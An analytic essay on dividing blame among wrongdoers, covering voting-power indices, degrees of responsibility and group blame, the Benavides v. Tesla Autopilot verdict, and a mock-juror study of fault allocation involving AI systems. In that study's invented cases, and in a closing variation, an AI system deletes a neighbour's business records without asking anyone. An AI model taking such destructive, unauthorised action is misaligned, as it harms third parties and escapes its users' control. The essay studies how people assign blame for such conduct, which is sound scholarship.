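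The Shapley value divides the harm equally among those who voted yes. The Banzhaf index falls as the vote gets closer, while the degree of responsibility rises. At 11 to 0, a director can join 1,024 coalitions of the other ten, and the director's vote completes a majority in the 252 that contain exactly five members. At 6 to 5, the other five yes voters can form 32 coalitions, and the sixth vote completes a majority only when added to all five. The index treats these coalitions as equally likely, even though all five did vote yes. This makes it a poor measure of responsibility for a vote that has already happened, unless one rescales the figures to add up to 1.

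Unlike the Shapley value, the degree of responsibility distinguishes a cause that was sufficient for a harm from one that was necessary. Each of the two campers has a degree of 1/2 if either fire alone could have destroyed the lodge, and 1 if it took both. But the degrees don't always add up to 1. They total 11/6 for an 11–0 vote and 6 for a 6–5 vote, so a court could not use them directly to divide damages.

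Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. A person who casts the only vote in a 1 to 0 election has the same degree, 1, as each of the 100 voters on the winning side of a 100 to 99 election, though those 100 might reasonably feel they share the responsibility. The Shapley value is 1 for the sole voter and 1/100 for each of the 100.

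The measure also handles contributions of different sizes poorly. In another of their examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. The porch would have held under either load alone, so both people were decisive and the definition gives each a degree of 1. Chockler and Halpern instead give each 1/2 and suggest adding weights so that the first person's degree is higher. The weights don't help, because they apply only when somebody else's action has to change first.

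Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the formula naive and lists some alternatives. One halves the degree for every change needed, which would give each director 1/32 at 11 to 0. Another counts how many different changes would make a vote decisive. Suppose one voter controls eight votes and another controls three, both vote yes, and they may split their votes. The smaller voter has a degree of 1/2, and would still have 1/2 if it controlled one vote and the larger voter controlled 1,000. But only three of the eight ways the larger voter could have voted differently make the smaller one decisive, so the second alternative gives the smaller voter 3/8. Halpern cites experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) as some evidence that people's judgments of responsibility roughly match the original formula. Later work by Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) suggests that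 people also consider how many ways a vote could have become decisive.

### What the voter believed

Chockler and Halpern reserve the word "blame" for a second measure, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations that the person considered possible before acting. If a director thought there was an 80 percent chance of an 11 to 0 vote and a 20 percent chance of a 6 to 5 vote, the director's degree of blame for voting yes is 0.8 × 1/6 + 0.2 × 1 = 1/3, regardless of how the others actually vote.

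Degree of responsibility and degree of blame can differ greatly. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle contains live bullets and the rest contain blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The degree of blame also depends on whether we use beliefs from before or after the harm. In an example that Chockler and Halpern borrow from Glenn Shafer, a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent, and a cold costs the neighbour $300. Before anyone is ill, the expected cost of spraying is $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one in three chance that the spraying made the difference, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3 and the corresponding damage is $100.

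This measure of blame leaves out how much a party would have had to sacrifice to act differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, added that factor in their formula for a single party's blame. They also found that reversing the formula for blame doesn't give a measure of praise. For example, we don't praise Bob for Tom being alive just because Bob could have shot him and didn't. They therefore compare a praiseworthy act only with the default, meaning what people would normally do. An act that takes more sacrifice earns more praise, unless one that takes less would have worked as well, and nobody earns praise for a good result they did not intend. A director who blocked the release only to embarrass a rival would therefore get no praise for the harm avoided.

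### Counting the ways in which a vote was necessary

In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) measure causal contribution without considering beliefs or costs. They start from the NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. An act can be a necessary element of several such sets, so they count these sets for each party and divide by the total for all parties, which makes the shares add up to 1.

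The result depends on which sets are counted. Lawyers and philosophers usually consider only minimal sufficient sets, in which every member is necessary for the outcome. Braham and van Hees test this on a committee of five that approves a proposal if member 1 votes yes or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote yes. There are five minimal sets: member 1 alone, and the four possible trios of the others. Member 1 belongs to one set and each of the others belongs to three, so member 1's share is only 1/13 and theirs are 3/13 each, even though member 1 could have approved the proposal alone.

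They therefore count every sufficient set in which a given vote is necessary, even if other votes in the set are superfluous. Member 1's vote is necessary in the 11 sets that combine it with at most two of the other votes. Each of the other votes is necessary in three sets.

| Measure | Member 1 | Each other member |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sets only | 1/13 (0.08) | 3/13 (0.23) |
| All sets in which the vote is necessary | 11/23 (0.48) | 3/23 (0.13) |
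| Shapley value | 3/5 (0.60) | 1/10 (0.10) |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The degree of responsibility is the same for everybody, because two other votes have to change before any member's vote becomes decisive.

Braham and van Hees prefer the Banzhaf index, rescaled to add up to 1. It gives each director in the majority a share of 1/11 when the vote is 11 to 0 and 1/6 when it is 6 to 5, the same as the Shapley value. They reject the Shapley value because they see no reason why the shares in two separate cases should add up when one combines the cases into a new causal structure. This is an objection to additivity, which Young's derivation of the Shapley value does not use.

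Braham and van Hees's approach has an advantage when parties contribute different amounts of the same thing. When one company supplied 100 units of asbestos and another supplied 5, the small supplier's Shapley share was zero. Their approach would split the exposure into 21 actions of 5 units each, any 20 of which are enough to cause the disease. The small supplier's share is then 1/21, the same as if 21 companies had supplied 5 units each.

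Braham and van Hees do not think that a causal share settles responsibility. Suppose that five voters have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, and a proposal needs 51. The first three vote for something they can foresee will harm an outsider. The third voter contributed nothing causally, because the first two had 55 votes between them, and neither could have passed the proposal with only the third voter's support. Had a fourth voter joined in, the first, third and fourth voters would have had enough votes to pass the proposal, but only with the third voter's 15. Braham and van Hees suggest that the third voter may still be blameworthy, since only luck made that vote irrelevant.

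Philosophers still debate whether causation comes in degrees. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) lists Braham and van Hees among those who hold that it does.

### Blaming a group for failing to coordinate

Judging blame by each party's beliefs creates a difficulty when many parties cause a harm together. Suppose 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish die if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman is 99.9 percent sure that at least ten others will overfish. His own overfishing makes a difference only if exactly nine others do, so it raises the probability of disaster by at most 0.001. Under the definition of blame for a single party, his blame can be no higher than that. His belief was also reasonable, since all the others did overfish. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found it "somewhat disconcerting" that each fisherman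 could get much less than an equal share of the blame. They suggested judging the fishermen as if they were one agent, and thought that Chockler and Halpern's measures might help to divide the blame among individuals. Each fisherman's degree of responsibility would be 1/91, because 90 others would have to hold back before his choice became decisive.

Friedenberg and Halpern worked out a definition for groups:

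group blame = (fall in the probability of the outcome that the group could have achieved) × (N − extra cost) / N

As before, the number N sets how much costs matter. The extra cost covers both the coordination and what the members then have to do, and the group's blame is the highest figure that any feasible plan yields. Because it would be very hard to model every meeting or lobbying campaign that might have changed the fishermen's behaviour, Friedenberg and Halpern assign a cost directly to each pattern of behaviour that such efforts could have produced. The group's blame depends on whether it could have coordinated and at what cost, regardless of whether anybody wanted to.

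At least 91 of the 100 fishermen have to hold back to save the fish. Suppose that all 100 could have made an agreement that was certain to work, at a cost of a quarter of N. Together they then have a blame of 0.75. A group of 90 or fewer that could restrain only its own members has no blame, because its restraint would not have saved the fish. The fishermen are all alike, so the Shapley value splits the 0.75 equally and gives each of them 0.0075.

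Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate the unequal case with a committee of seven. A bill needs four votes to pass, and everyone agrees that passing it would be better, but members may have outside reasons to vote no, such as their constituents' opinions. Members 1 to 5 vote no and the bill fails. Before the vote, member 1 believes that each of the others is 60 percent likely to vote yes. She also believes that any n members can apply social pressure at a cost of 100 each, raising everyone's probability of voting yes by 5n percentage points. Changing her own vote would cost another 2,000. Member 6 shares her beliefs but votes yes, and each of the other members' beliefs differ from hers in one respect.

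| Member | Difference from member 1 | Group's blame | Member's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | Changing her own vote costs only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | Pressure adds 3 points per person | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | Pressure costs 150 per person | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | Others are only 40 percent likely to vote yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | Voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The group's blame, calculated using member 1's beliefs, comes from a plan in which all seven apply pressure. This plan raises the probability that the bill passes without her vote from 0.544 to 0.998, a gain of 0.453 when calculated from the unrounded probabilities. An N of 5,000 fits the published figures. With that N, the cost of 700 reduces the gain to 0.453 × (1 − 700/5,000) = 0.390.

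Member 3 thinks that pressure works less well. The group could therefore have done less, and its blame falls from 0.390 to 0.317, but her own share rises from 0.073 to 0.079. With the same N, this is because of how much each woman adds depending on when she joins. Member 1 adds 0.196 if she joins first but only 0.003 if she joins last, because pressure from the other six has already made each of them 90 percent likely to vote yes. Member 3 adds slightly less if she joins first, 0.183, but 0.026 if she joins last. What one member could have done matters more when the group's collective remedies are weak.

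The shares in the last column come from different sets of beliefs, so adding them up would be meaningless. If member 1's beliefs are used for everyone, the other six members have shares of about 0.053 each, and all seven shares add up to 0.390. Anyone who wants to divide the blame for the failed bill must first decide whose beliefs to use, or what a reasonable member would have believed. This decision can matter more than the choice of formula, since the group's blame is 0.390 under the original beliefs and 0.560 under member 5's more pessimistic ones.

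### New members and quarrels

Indices of voting power sometimes behave strangely when a group changes. *Power and size* (Brams and Affuso, 1976) described the paradox of new members, with real cases from the US Electoral College and the European Community's Council of Ministers. From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in the Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Proposals from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Every other country had an even number of votes, so their combined votes could never total 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. Its Shapley value and Banzhaf index were both zero.

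When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percent (2 of 58), but its votes could now be decisive. A decision needed 41 votes, so Luxembourg could decide the outcome when, for example, the only others in favour were the four largest countries, with ten votes each. Its Shapley value rose from zero to about 0.01.

Luxembourg's vote could sometimes matter under the old voting rules. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that decisions without a Commission proposal also needed the approval of four of the six countries. If only the three large countries were otherwise in favour, Luxembourg could provide the fourth approval.

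Montero (2010), in *The Paradox of New Members in the EU Council of Ministers*, notes that adding members can increase an existing member's power even if its votes and the decision rule stay the same. The overloaded bridge shows the same effect in a liability case. If only A and B had left loads on it, B's Shapley share would be zero, because A's load was enough to collapse the bridge and B's was not. With C's load added, B and C together could also have collapsed it, and B's share rises to 16.7%. So a wrongdoer's share can go up because somebody else also did wrong. This is less odd for blame than for power, since B's load was superfluous until C's made it part of a combination that could cause the collapse. But a defendant can't assume that bringing more parties into a case will reduce its own share, and may even have a reason to keep them out.

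The quarrelling paradox arises when two members gain power by refusing to cooperate. Unsurprisingly, a quarrel can also benefit a third party. In an example from the blog post *Voting power (7)*, parties with 49, 48 and 3 votes are equally powerful when a decision needs 51, and the small party gains if the two large ones quarrel. The paradox itself occurs when three members have 3, 2 and 2 votes and a decision needs 5. The largest member is necessary in three winning coalitions and each of the others in one, so the rescaled Banzhaf shares are 60, 20 and 20 percent. If the two smaller members refuse ever to vote together, the coalition of all three cannot form. The counts become 2, 1 and 1, which raises each quarreller's share to 25 percent and lowers the largest member's to 50 percent.

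For blame, this would mean that two people could increase their shares by falling out. Friedenberg and Halpern's scheme avoids that result in the example because it requires a group to have at least as much blame as any smaller group within it. If three people could have prevented a harm but two of them won't work together, the three can still do whatever the largest member and one of the others could have done. A quarrel that only removes options never increases what either person adds to any group, so by strong monotonicity it can't increase their shares. It could reduce them, which might tempt colleagues to claim that they were unwilling to work together. Friedenberg and Halpern would answer that unwillingness to coordinate is no excuse if coordination was feasible.

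Other quarrels are harder to deal with. Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *A General Framework for a Class of Quarrels*, distinguish twelve kinds and prove that some of them raise a quarreller's power on any proposed measure. These quarrels give people a reason to join a coalition to sabotage it, and Abizadeh and Vetta conclude that they are not a reasonable test of a measure. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*, similarly doubt that most of the paradoxes can show which measure is better. The paradoxes are therefore weak grounds for choosing between the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, but they show how a share can depend on facts about other people.

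### Can collective blame be divided at all?

All these divisions face an objection from the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour belongs to no single ingredient. The fishermen example seems to support him. Judged one at a time, the fishermen have at most 0.001 of blame each, or 0.1 in total, while the group has 0.75. Most of the group's blame is for a failure to coordinate, which no fisherman could have fixed alone. The Shapley value divides the blame for that failure into a hundred equal parts. Equal shares are easy to defend because the fishermen are all alike, but the assumption that individuals must bear all of the blame comes from the efficiency principle. Friedenberg and Halpern justify that principle by saying that it "essentially encapsulates what we are trying to do". This explains their aim but doesn't answer Cooper's doubt that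 it is always achievable.

Still, the objection doesn't apply to every case. In a chain of injuries, a court can often identify which damage followed from which mistake. A court can also divide the damages even if blame is indivisible. If it refuses to, and the victim has recovered everything from one wrongdoer, that wrongdoer bears the whole cost just because the victim happened to sue them. Cooper's argument is most convincing about moral blame, especially when an organisation can bear that blame. The directors' company can apologise, pay and change its rules, but the fishermen have no such organisation, so if none of them has a share of the blame, nobody is accountable for what happened to the fish.

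One can also accept Friedenberg and Halpern's measure of a group's blame without taking their second step of dividing it. The objection doesn't apply to the degree of responsibility either, because that measure was not meant to add up to a whole. After an 11 to 0 vote, one could consistently hold the company fully to blame, give each director a degree of responsibility of 1/6, and charge each of them 1/11 of the damages.

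## A driver and a driving system: the Benavides v. Tesla verdict

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the responsibility for a fatal crash to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla, whose driver-assistance system he was using. Because there are only two parties, it is fairly easy to work out what one would have to assume for this split to make sense.

### The crash and the verdict

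On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on a two-lane road near his home in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which steers within the lane and controls the car's speed. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62 while the car kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

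According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car then detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it neither braked nor warned McGee about them. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot switched itself off and showed a visual alert that gave no reason. The car ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

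McGee admitted that if he had been watching the road, he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at his speed. He also testified that he knew it was his job, not the car's, to react to stop signs, but he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In three months of ownership he had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued using Autopilot. Tesla's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on roads like this one.

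Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, and McGee was not a defendant in the case. Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, reported that Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation claims but let part of the inadequate warnings claim go ahead. The design defect claim also reached the jury. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) listed the three alleged defects: drivers could use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, it checked their attention only through the steering wheel, and the automatic brakes responded only to objects in the car's path.

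The jury gave its verdict on August 1, 2025, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts the harm at about $129 million and Tesla's 33 percent share at about $43 million. Because liability is proportionate, the verdict doesn't order anyone to pay the driver's share of about $86 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

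In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, still listed the case as pending in August 2026.

### Can causation explain 33 and 67?

Suppose the crash required both McGee's inattention and Tesla's faulty design. Measured against a baseline where neither party is at fault, v is 0 if only one party is at fault and 100 if both are. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index both give each party 50, and each party's counterfactual contribution is 100. The core allows any division of the 100. On these assumptions, causation alone cannot produce the split of 67 for McGee and 33 for Tesla, but a weighted Shapley value can if McGee's fault has twice the weight of Tesla's.

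The assumption that both were necessary is open to doubt. The parties agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe, so it is reasonable to set v at 0 for Tesla alone. But an inattentive driver might have crashed in a car without the defects too. If the probability of that is p, the expected harm from the driver alone is 100p, and the shares become:

driver's Shapley share = 50 + 50p

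Tesla's Shapley share = 50 − 50p

If p is 0.34, Tesla's share is exactly 33 percent. So anyone who thinks McGee had about a one in three chance of crashing anyway can reach the jury's percentages without judging either party more at fault.

Other combinations of probability and weight also produce the jury's 33 percent. The driver alone accounts for 100p percent of the harm, and only the remaining 100(1 − p) percent required both parties. If Tesla's fault has a weight of w and the driver's has 1 − w, Tesla's share is 100(1 − p) × w percent. The table gives the weight needed at each probability.

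| Probability of a crash anyway (p) | Tesla's counterfactual contribution | Tesla's Shapley share | Weight on Tesla's fault that gives 33 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 40 | 0.41 |
| 0.34 | 66 | 33 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 0.66 |
| 0.67 | 33 | 16.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | None |

Tesla's 33 percent share of responsibility isn't enough to work out both p, the probability that the harm would have happened without Tesla's defects, and the weight of Tesla's fault relative to the driver's. If p is above 0.67, no weights can justify the verdict, because Tesla would be paying for more harm than its defects added. If p is 0.5, the 33 percent implies that Tesla was about twice as much at fault as the driver, the reverse of what the verdict seems to mean.

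Courts do not normally scale damages by p. A plaintiff usually has to show that the defect more probably than not contributed to the harm, so the plaintiff should lose if p is above one half. If p is below one half, the defect counts as a cause and the jury compares the parties' fault. Weights of one to two are therefore the more natural legal reading of the verdict, though a juror who thought McGee might well have crashed anyway could easily have assigned Tesla a lower percentage for that reason.

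The evidence about p was thin. Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, accepted that McGee could have crashed while distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without it. Mary Cummings, another of their experts, conceded that she could not know whether McGee would have picked up the phone without Autopilot. But she thought the changes Tesla made in a later recall would probably have prevented the crash, because the system would probably have suspended his use of Autopilot that day.

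The probability also depends on which defect we imagine Tesla fixing. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, McGee would have had to steer. Suppose, for illustration, that he had a 0.6 probability of still reaching for the phone and, if he did, a 0.5 probability of crashing. Then p is 0.3 and Tesla's share is 35. If he was certain to reach for it and then had a 0.8 probability of crashing, p is 0.8 and Tesla's share is 10. Better automatic braking requires a different calculation because it might have stopped the car whatever McGee did with his phone, unless his foot on the accelerator overrode it.

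Tesla argues that McGee was the sole cause, which would make p equal to 1 and Tesla's share 0. It says tests of the most advanced cars of 2019 showed that none could have avoided a crash at his speed. This is a good answer to the complaint about braking but a weaker one to the other two, because a car that refused to engage Autopilot on that road, or had already suspended a driver with McGee's record, might have changed his behaviour before any braking was needed.

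Tesla, one of the parties, also held much of the evidence for v. It told the plaintiffs that it did not have the crash data, but an outside researcher recovered some of it. Electrek reports that Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations.

### Why punitive damages fall outside the division

The efficiency principle requires the shares to add up to the harm, which the jury valued at about $129 million. The verdict against Tesla was $243 million, almost twice that. No division of the harm can produce that figure, because $200 million of it does not correspond to any loss the victims suffered. That amount is a penalty meant to punish Tesla's conduct and deter similar conduct. Treating it as part of v would mean that the crash did more damage because the jury disapproved of one of the parties.

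For the same reason, a small share of the harm doesn't rule out a large penalty. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to the award partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a company could be reckless and still account for only a third of a harm, if somebody else was more reckless. Tesla's own argument is more relevant because it concerns the company's conduct, whatever the driver's share. Tesla argues that Florida law requires clear and convincing evidence of a disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter, and that its design and warnings came nowhere near that.

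The division of harm can still affect the size of the penalty. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to limit the punitive damages, if it upholds them, to three times the compensatory damages that Tesla itself owes. Tesla puts those at $42.3 million, so the limit would be about $127 million. A limit based on compensatory damages for the whole harm would be $387 million, well above the $200 million in punitive damages awarded. Under the states' rule, each extra percentage point of responsibility assigned to Tesla would cost it about $1.3 million in compensation and raise the limit on punitive damages by about $3.9 million.

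The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that such verdicts will make manufacturers abandon new safety features. Liability can discourage a feature that prevents many crashes but contributes to a few, because the manufacturer isn't paid for the crashes it prevents. But the plaintiffs wanted Tesla to limit where drivers could use Autopilot and to check drivers' attention better, not to abandon the feature.

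### The nearest human

The driver's 67 percent raises the opposite worry, that people will blame whoever happens to be at the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and its makers. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) uses the similar term "liability sink" for an operator who takes the blame for the outputs of an AI system they did not create and may not understand.

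McGee is an atypical example because he was pressing the accelerator, could have seen the junction for 11 seconds, and said that nothing prevented him from avoiding the crash. He had also accepted the task of supervising the car. Autopilot was a "Level 2" system in the industry's classification, which means the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible for the driving. Ryan and colleagues would call this role responsibility, the duties that come with a particular job, which they distinguish from causal, legal and moral responsibility.

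Someone who accepts a task may still be unable to do it well, though. The US road safety regulator concluded that Autopilot controlled much of the driving but did too little to keep drivers attentive, and that its name encouraged drivers to trust it too much. A California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's use of the name in its marketing was misleading, and Tesla has since dropped it, according to Electrek (2026). Tesla had also recorded McGee's misuse of the system without significantly restricting his access to it. A company has a weaker claim to rely on a person's promise to supervise when it knows that person keeps failing to do so.

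Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla usually blames the driver in these cases, and that the jury cleared the company in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking. *Benavides* was the first such trial with a victim outside the car. McGee accepted his role, which may justify giving him a larger share of responsibility than Tesla, but that gives Tesla no defence against the victims, who never agreed to rely on him.

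In the formal schemes, the moral crumple zone comes from the baseline. We set v at 0 for Tesla alone because a perfectly attentive driver would have avoided the crash. If we instead compare McGee with an ordinary careful person who has been supervising a reliable machine for some time, that person might sometimes miss the junction too. Let q be the probability of a crash with such a driver and the defective system. Then:

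Tesla's Shapley share = 50 × (1 + q − p)

With p at 0.3, Tesla's share is 35 if q is 0 and 55 if q is 0.4. In this case q was probably low, because the view was long and clear. If a system gives its supervisor two seconds to react, q could be close to 1, and a baseline of perfect attention would shift much of the blame to a supervisor who could hardly have done better.

### A causal model for one person and one AI system

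In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) proposed a method for dividing responsibility between a human and an AI system without the Shapley value. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and random influences. One can replace an equation, such as the one for who makes a decision, and calculate what would have happened.

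Their method compares a system in which the AI decides most cases and passes the uncertain ones to a human with a system in which the human decides everything. The blame for introducing the AI is the resulting rise in the probability of a wrong decision, reduced if the AI saves money or time. For a particular error, the method asks whether the human would have made it too, and whether the AI had asked for help:

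| Would the human alone have made the error? | Did the AI ask for help? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The human |
| Yes | No | The AI and the designer of the rule for asking |
| No | No | The AI and the designer of the rule for asking |

Qi and colleagues tested this on a dataset of 5,863 chest X-rays, with a weak image-recognition model as the AI and a stronger one standing in for a human doctor. Letting the weak model decide the cases it was confident about lowered the accuracy score from 0.896 to 0.831, and they treat this drop of 0.065 as the blame for introducing the AI. Of the 158 errors, the simulated doctor would have avoided 73 and made the other 85 too, but the AI had asked for help with only two of those 85. The simulated doctor is therefore responsible for two errors, and the AI and the designer for 156.

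In 83 of the 156, asking for help would not have changed the result. Qi and colleagues accept that blaming the AI for these may seem counterintuitive, but think a responsible AI system should always consider that a human might do better. This is a judgment about how the AI ought to behave, whereas a causal measure such as the Shapley value would give the AI no share of those errors. The method also provides no way to divide responsibility between the AI and the designer.

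Their other case study is less convincing. They replaced one of two human graders of school essays with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and measured how well the new grades agreed with the original ones. Agreement was 0.478, where 1 is perfect, so they put the blame at 0.522. But a different human grader would not have agreed perfectly with the original one either. Their own definition requires a comparison with what humans would have achieved, and here they assume that humans make no errors.

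Qi and colleagues reject the Shapley value partly because it may assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a task. It would do so if v measured the work done, but if v measures the harm that each group's faults would have caused, a party that did most of the work without fault gets no blame.

The method does not suit a driver who supervises continuously, and Qi and colleagues say that it does not yet cover sequences of decisions. If one applies it to McGee anyway, it assigns all the responsibility to one side. Suppose he would also have crashed without Autopilot. If the system never requested his help, Autopilot and its designers are entirely responsible. If the alert 1.65 seconds before the impact counts as a request, McGee is entirely responsible. At the time of the alert, he was about 150 feet from the Tahoe and looking for his phone.

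## Mock jurors and the AI system that cannot be made to pay

The *Benavides* jury divided fault between a driver and Tesla, but it couldn't assign any to Autopilot, because an AI system is not a legal person and nobody can sue it or collect damages from it. Some jurors may still blame the AI, and a real verdict doesn't show who ends up with that blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI, first with the AI system on the list of parties and then without it.

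### Four invented lawsuits

Each participant judged two of four cases. In each case, a victim who lost $100,000 sues both the person who used an AI system and the company that developed and deployed it.

- Fake kidnapping: a fan makes recordings in which an influencer seems to cry that she has been kidnapped, one with the AI system and the others with ordinary software. A scammer plays one of them, nobody knows which, to her husband, who pays without phoning her.
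- Weight-loss plan: a man passes on an AI-written diet to a friend, with its warning about kidney conditions, and adds his own advice to fast. The friend has a kidney condition, ignores the warning and ends up in hospital.
- Leaked manuscript: an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to get feedback. The company trains its system on the upload, other users extract long passages, and the author loses a book deal.
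- Data loss: a restaurant owner asks the system to fix a slow website on a server shared with a neighbour. The system deletes the neighbour's business records without asking.

Participants first learned that conduct counts as legally relevant fault only if a careful person would have acted differently, the harm would probably not have happened without the conduct, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. In the first phase, they divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In the second, they learned that the system could bear no fault and divided the fault among the other three. In the third, they divided it among those three again after learning how a court would turn their percentages into money. Each record contains one participant's answers on one case.

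Of the 190 participants who passed the reading checks on both cases, 69 (36 percent) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once. The system received fault in 97 of the 389 usable records. The rate was 40 percent in the manuscript case and 37 percent in the data loss case. It was only 16 percent in the kidnapping case, where nobody could show that the AI recording had played a part, and 10 percent in the diet case, where a doctor had testified that the diet was safe.

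Participants mostly blamed the system when it had done something harmful. The share of fault they gave it was only weakly correlated with how far they thought AI systems could plan (0.12) or feel (0.11), and the true correlations may be zero. One participant assigned the system 65 percent of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first". Another assigned it 35 percent for the same deletion, but added that the system could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

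Participants had also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party contributed to the harm, intended it, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. In the second phase, the party with the worse answers received at least as much fault in 84 percent of the pairs that Nguyen and colleagues compared, and in 58 percent when the shares were shuffled at random. But when two parties had identical answers, their shares were within ten points of each other in only 37 percent of pairs, compared with 27 percent by chance. Mock jurors therefore usually ranked the parties in line with their own answers, but fell far short of the symmetry principle. This is a rough test of symmetry, because two parties can match on all four questions and still differ in how much they contributed.

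### Where the blame went

To measure where the system's fault went, one has to decide where it ought to have gone. Nguyen and colleagues used two standards. Under the absolute reference, the deployer takes over all of the system's fault and nobody else's share changes. Under the proportional reference, everyone's share grows by the same factor:

proportional reference for a party = 100 × its first share / (100 − the system's share)

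Participant P099 gave the system 15 percent of the fault for the leaked manuscript. P167 and P033 started from the same figures.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Absolute reference | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Proportional reference | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
| P099's second answer | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| P167's second answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
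| P033's second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

By the absolute reference, P099 moved 2 points of the system's fault to the victim and 6 to the user, which Nguyen and colleagues call blame leakage. By the proportional reference, P099 moved nothing, because the new figures are the old ones scaled up and rounded. P167 shows no leakage by the absolute reference, and P033 shows leakage by both.

Across all participants, 71 of the 97 records (73 percent) leaked by the absolute reference: 23 to the victim only, 31 to the user only and 17 to both. By the proportional reference, 26 of 95 (27 percent) leaked: 10 to the victim only, 13 to the user only and 3 to both. The second count excludes two records in which the system had all of the fault, because there were no other shares to scale up.

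The headline figure of 73 percent therefore depends on the view that a deployer should be held responsible for everything its system does. Nguyen and colleagues set out arguments for that view without endorsing it. The lower figure is better evidence that removing the system made some jurors harsher towards the victim or the user. Even then, "leakage" describes only part of what happened. P033 had only 15 points to reassign but also took 10 from the deployer, so the victim and the user gained 25 between them.

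No participant divided the fault a second time with the system still on the list, so it is hard to say how much of this was participants simply changing their minds. They saw their earlier answers, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The shares also had to add up to 100, so a juror who thought that 15 percent of the fault belonged to no human or company could not record that in the second phase.

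The participants also differed from typical jurors. They were paid volunteers recruited through the research website Prolific, and all had a university degree and had completed at least 100 earlier studies. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 gave up, some presumably at the compulsory test on legal concepts. The results show that careful readers can shift blame in this way, but not how often jurors would do so in a courtroom.

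### What should happen to the other shares?

Suppose, in a variation on the data loss, that the deployer carelessly set its product to clear old files from any server, and that the system also decided by itself to delete them. Either fault would have destroyed the neighbour's records, a harm of 100, but only with the password that the user carelessly handed over. This is the same game as the one with a user and two careless companies, so the Shapley shares are 66.7 for the user and 16.7 each for the deployer and the system.

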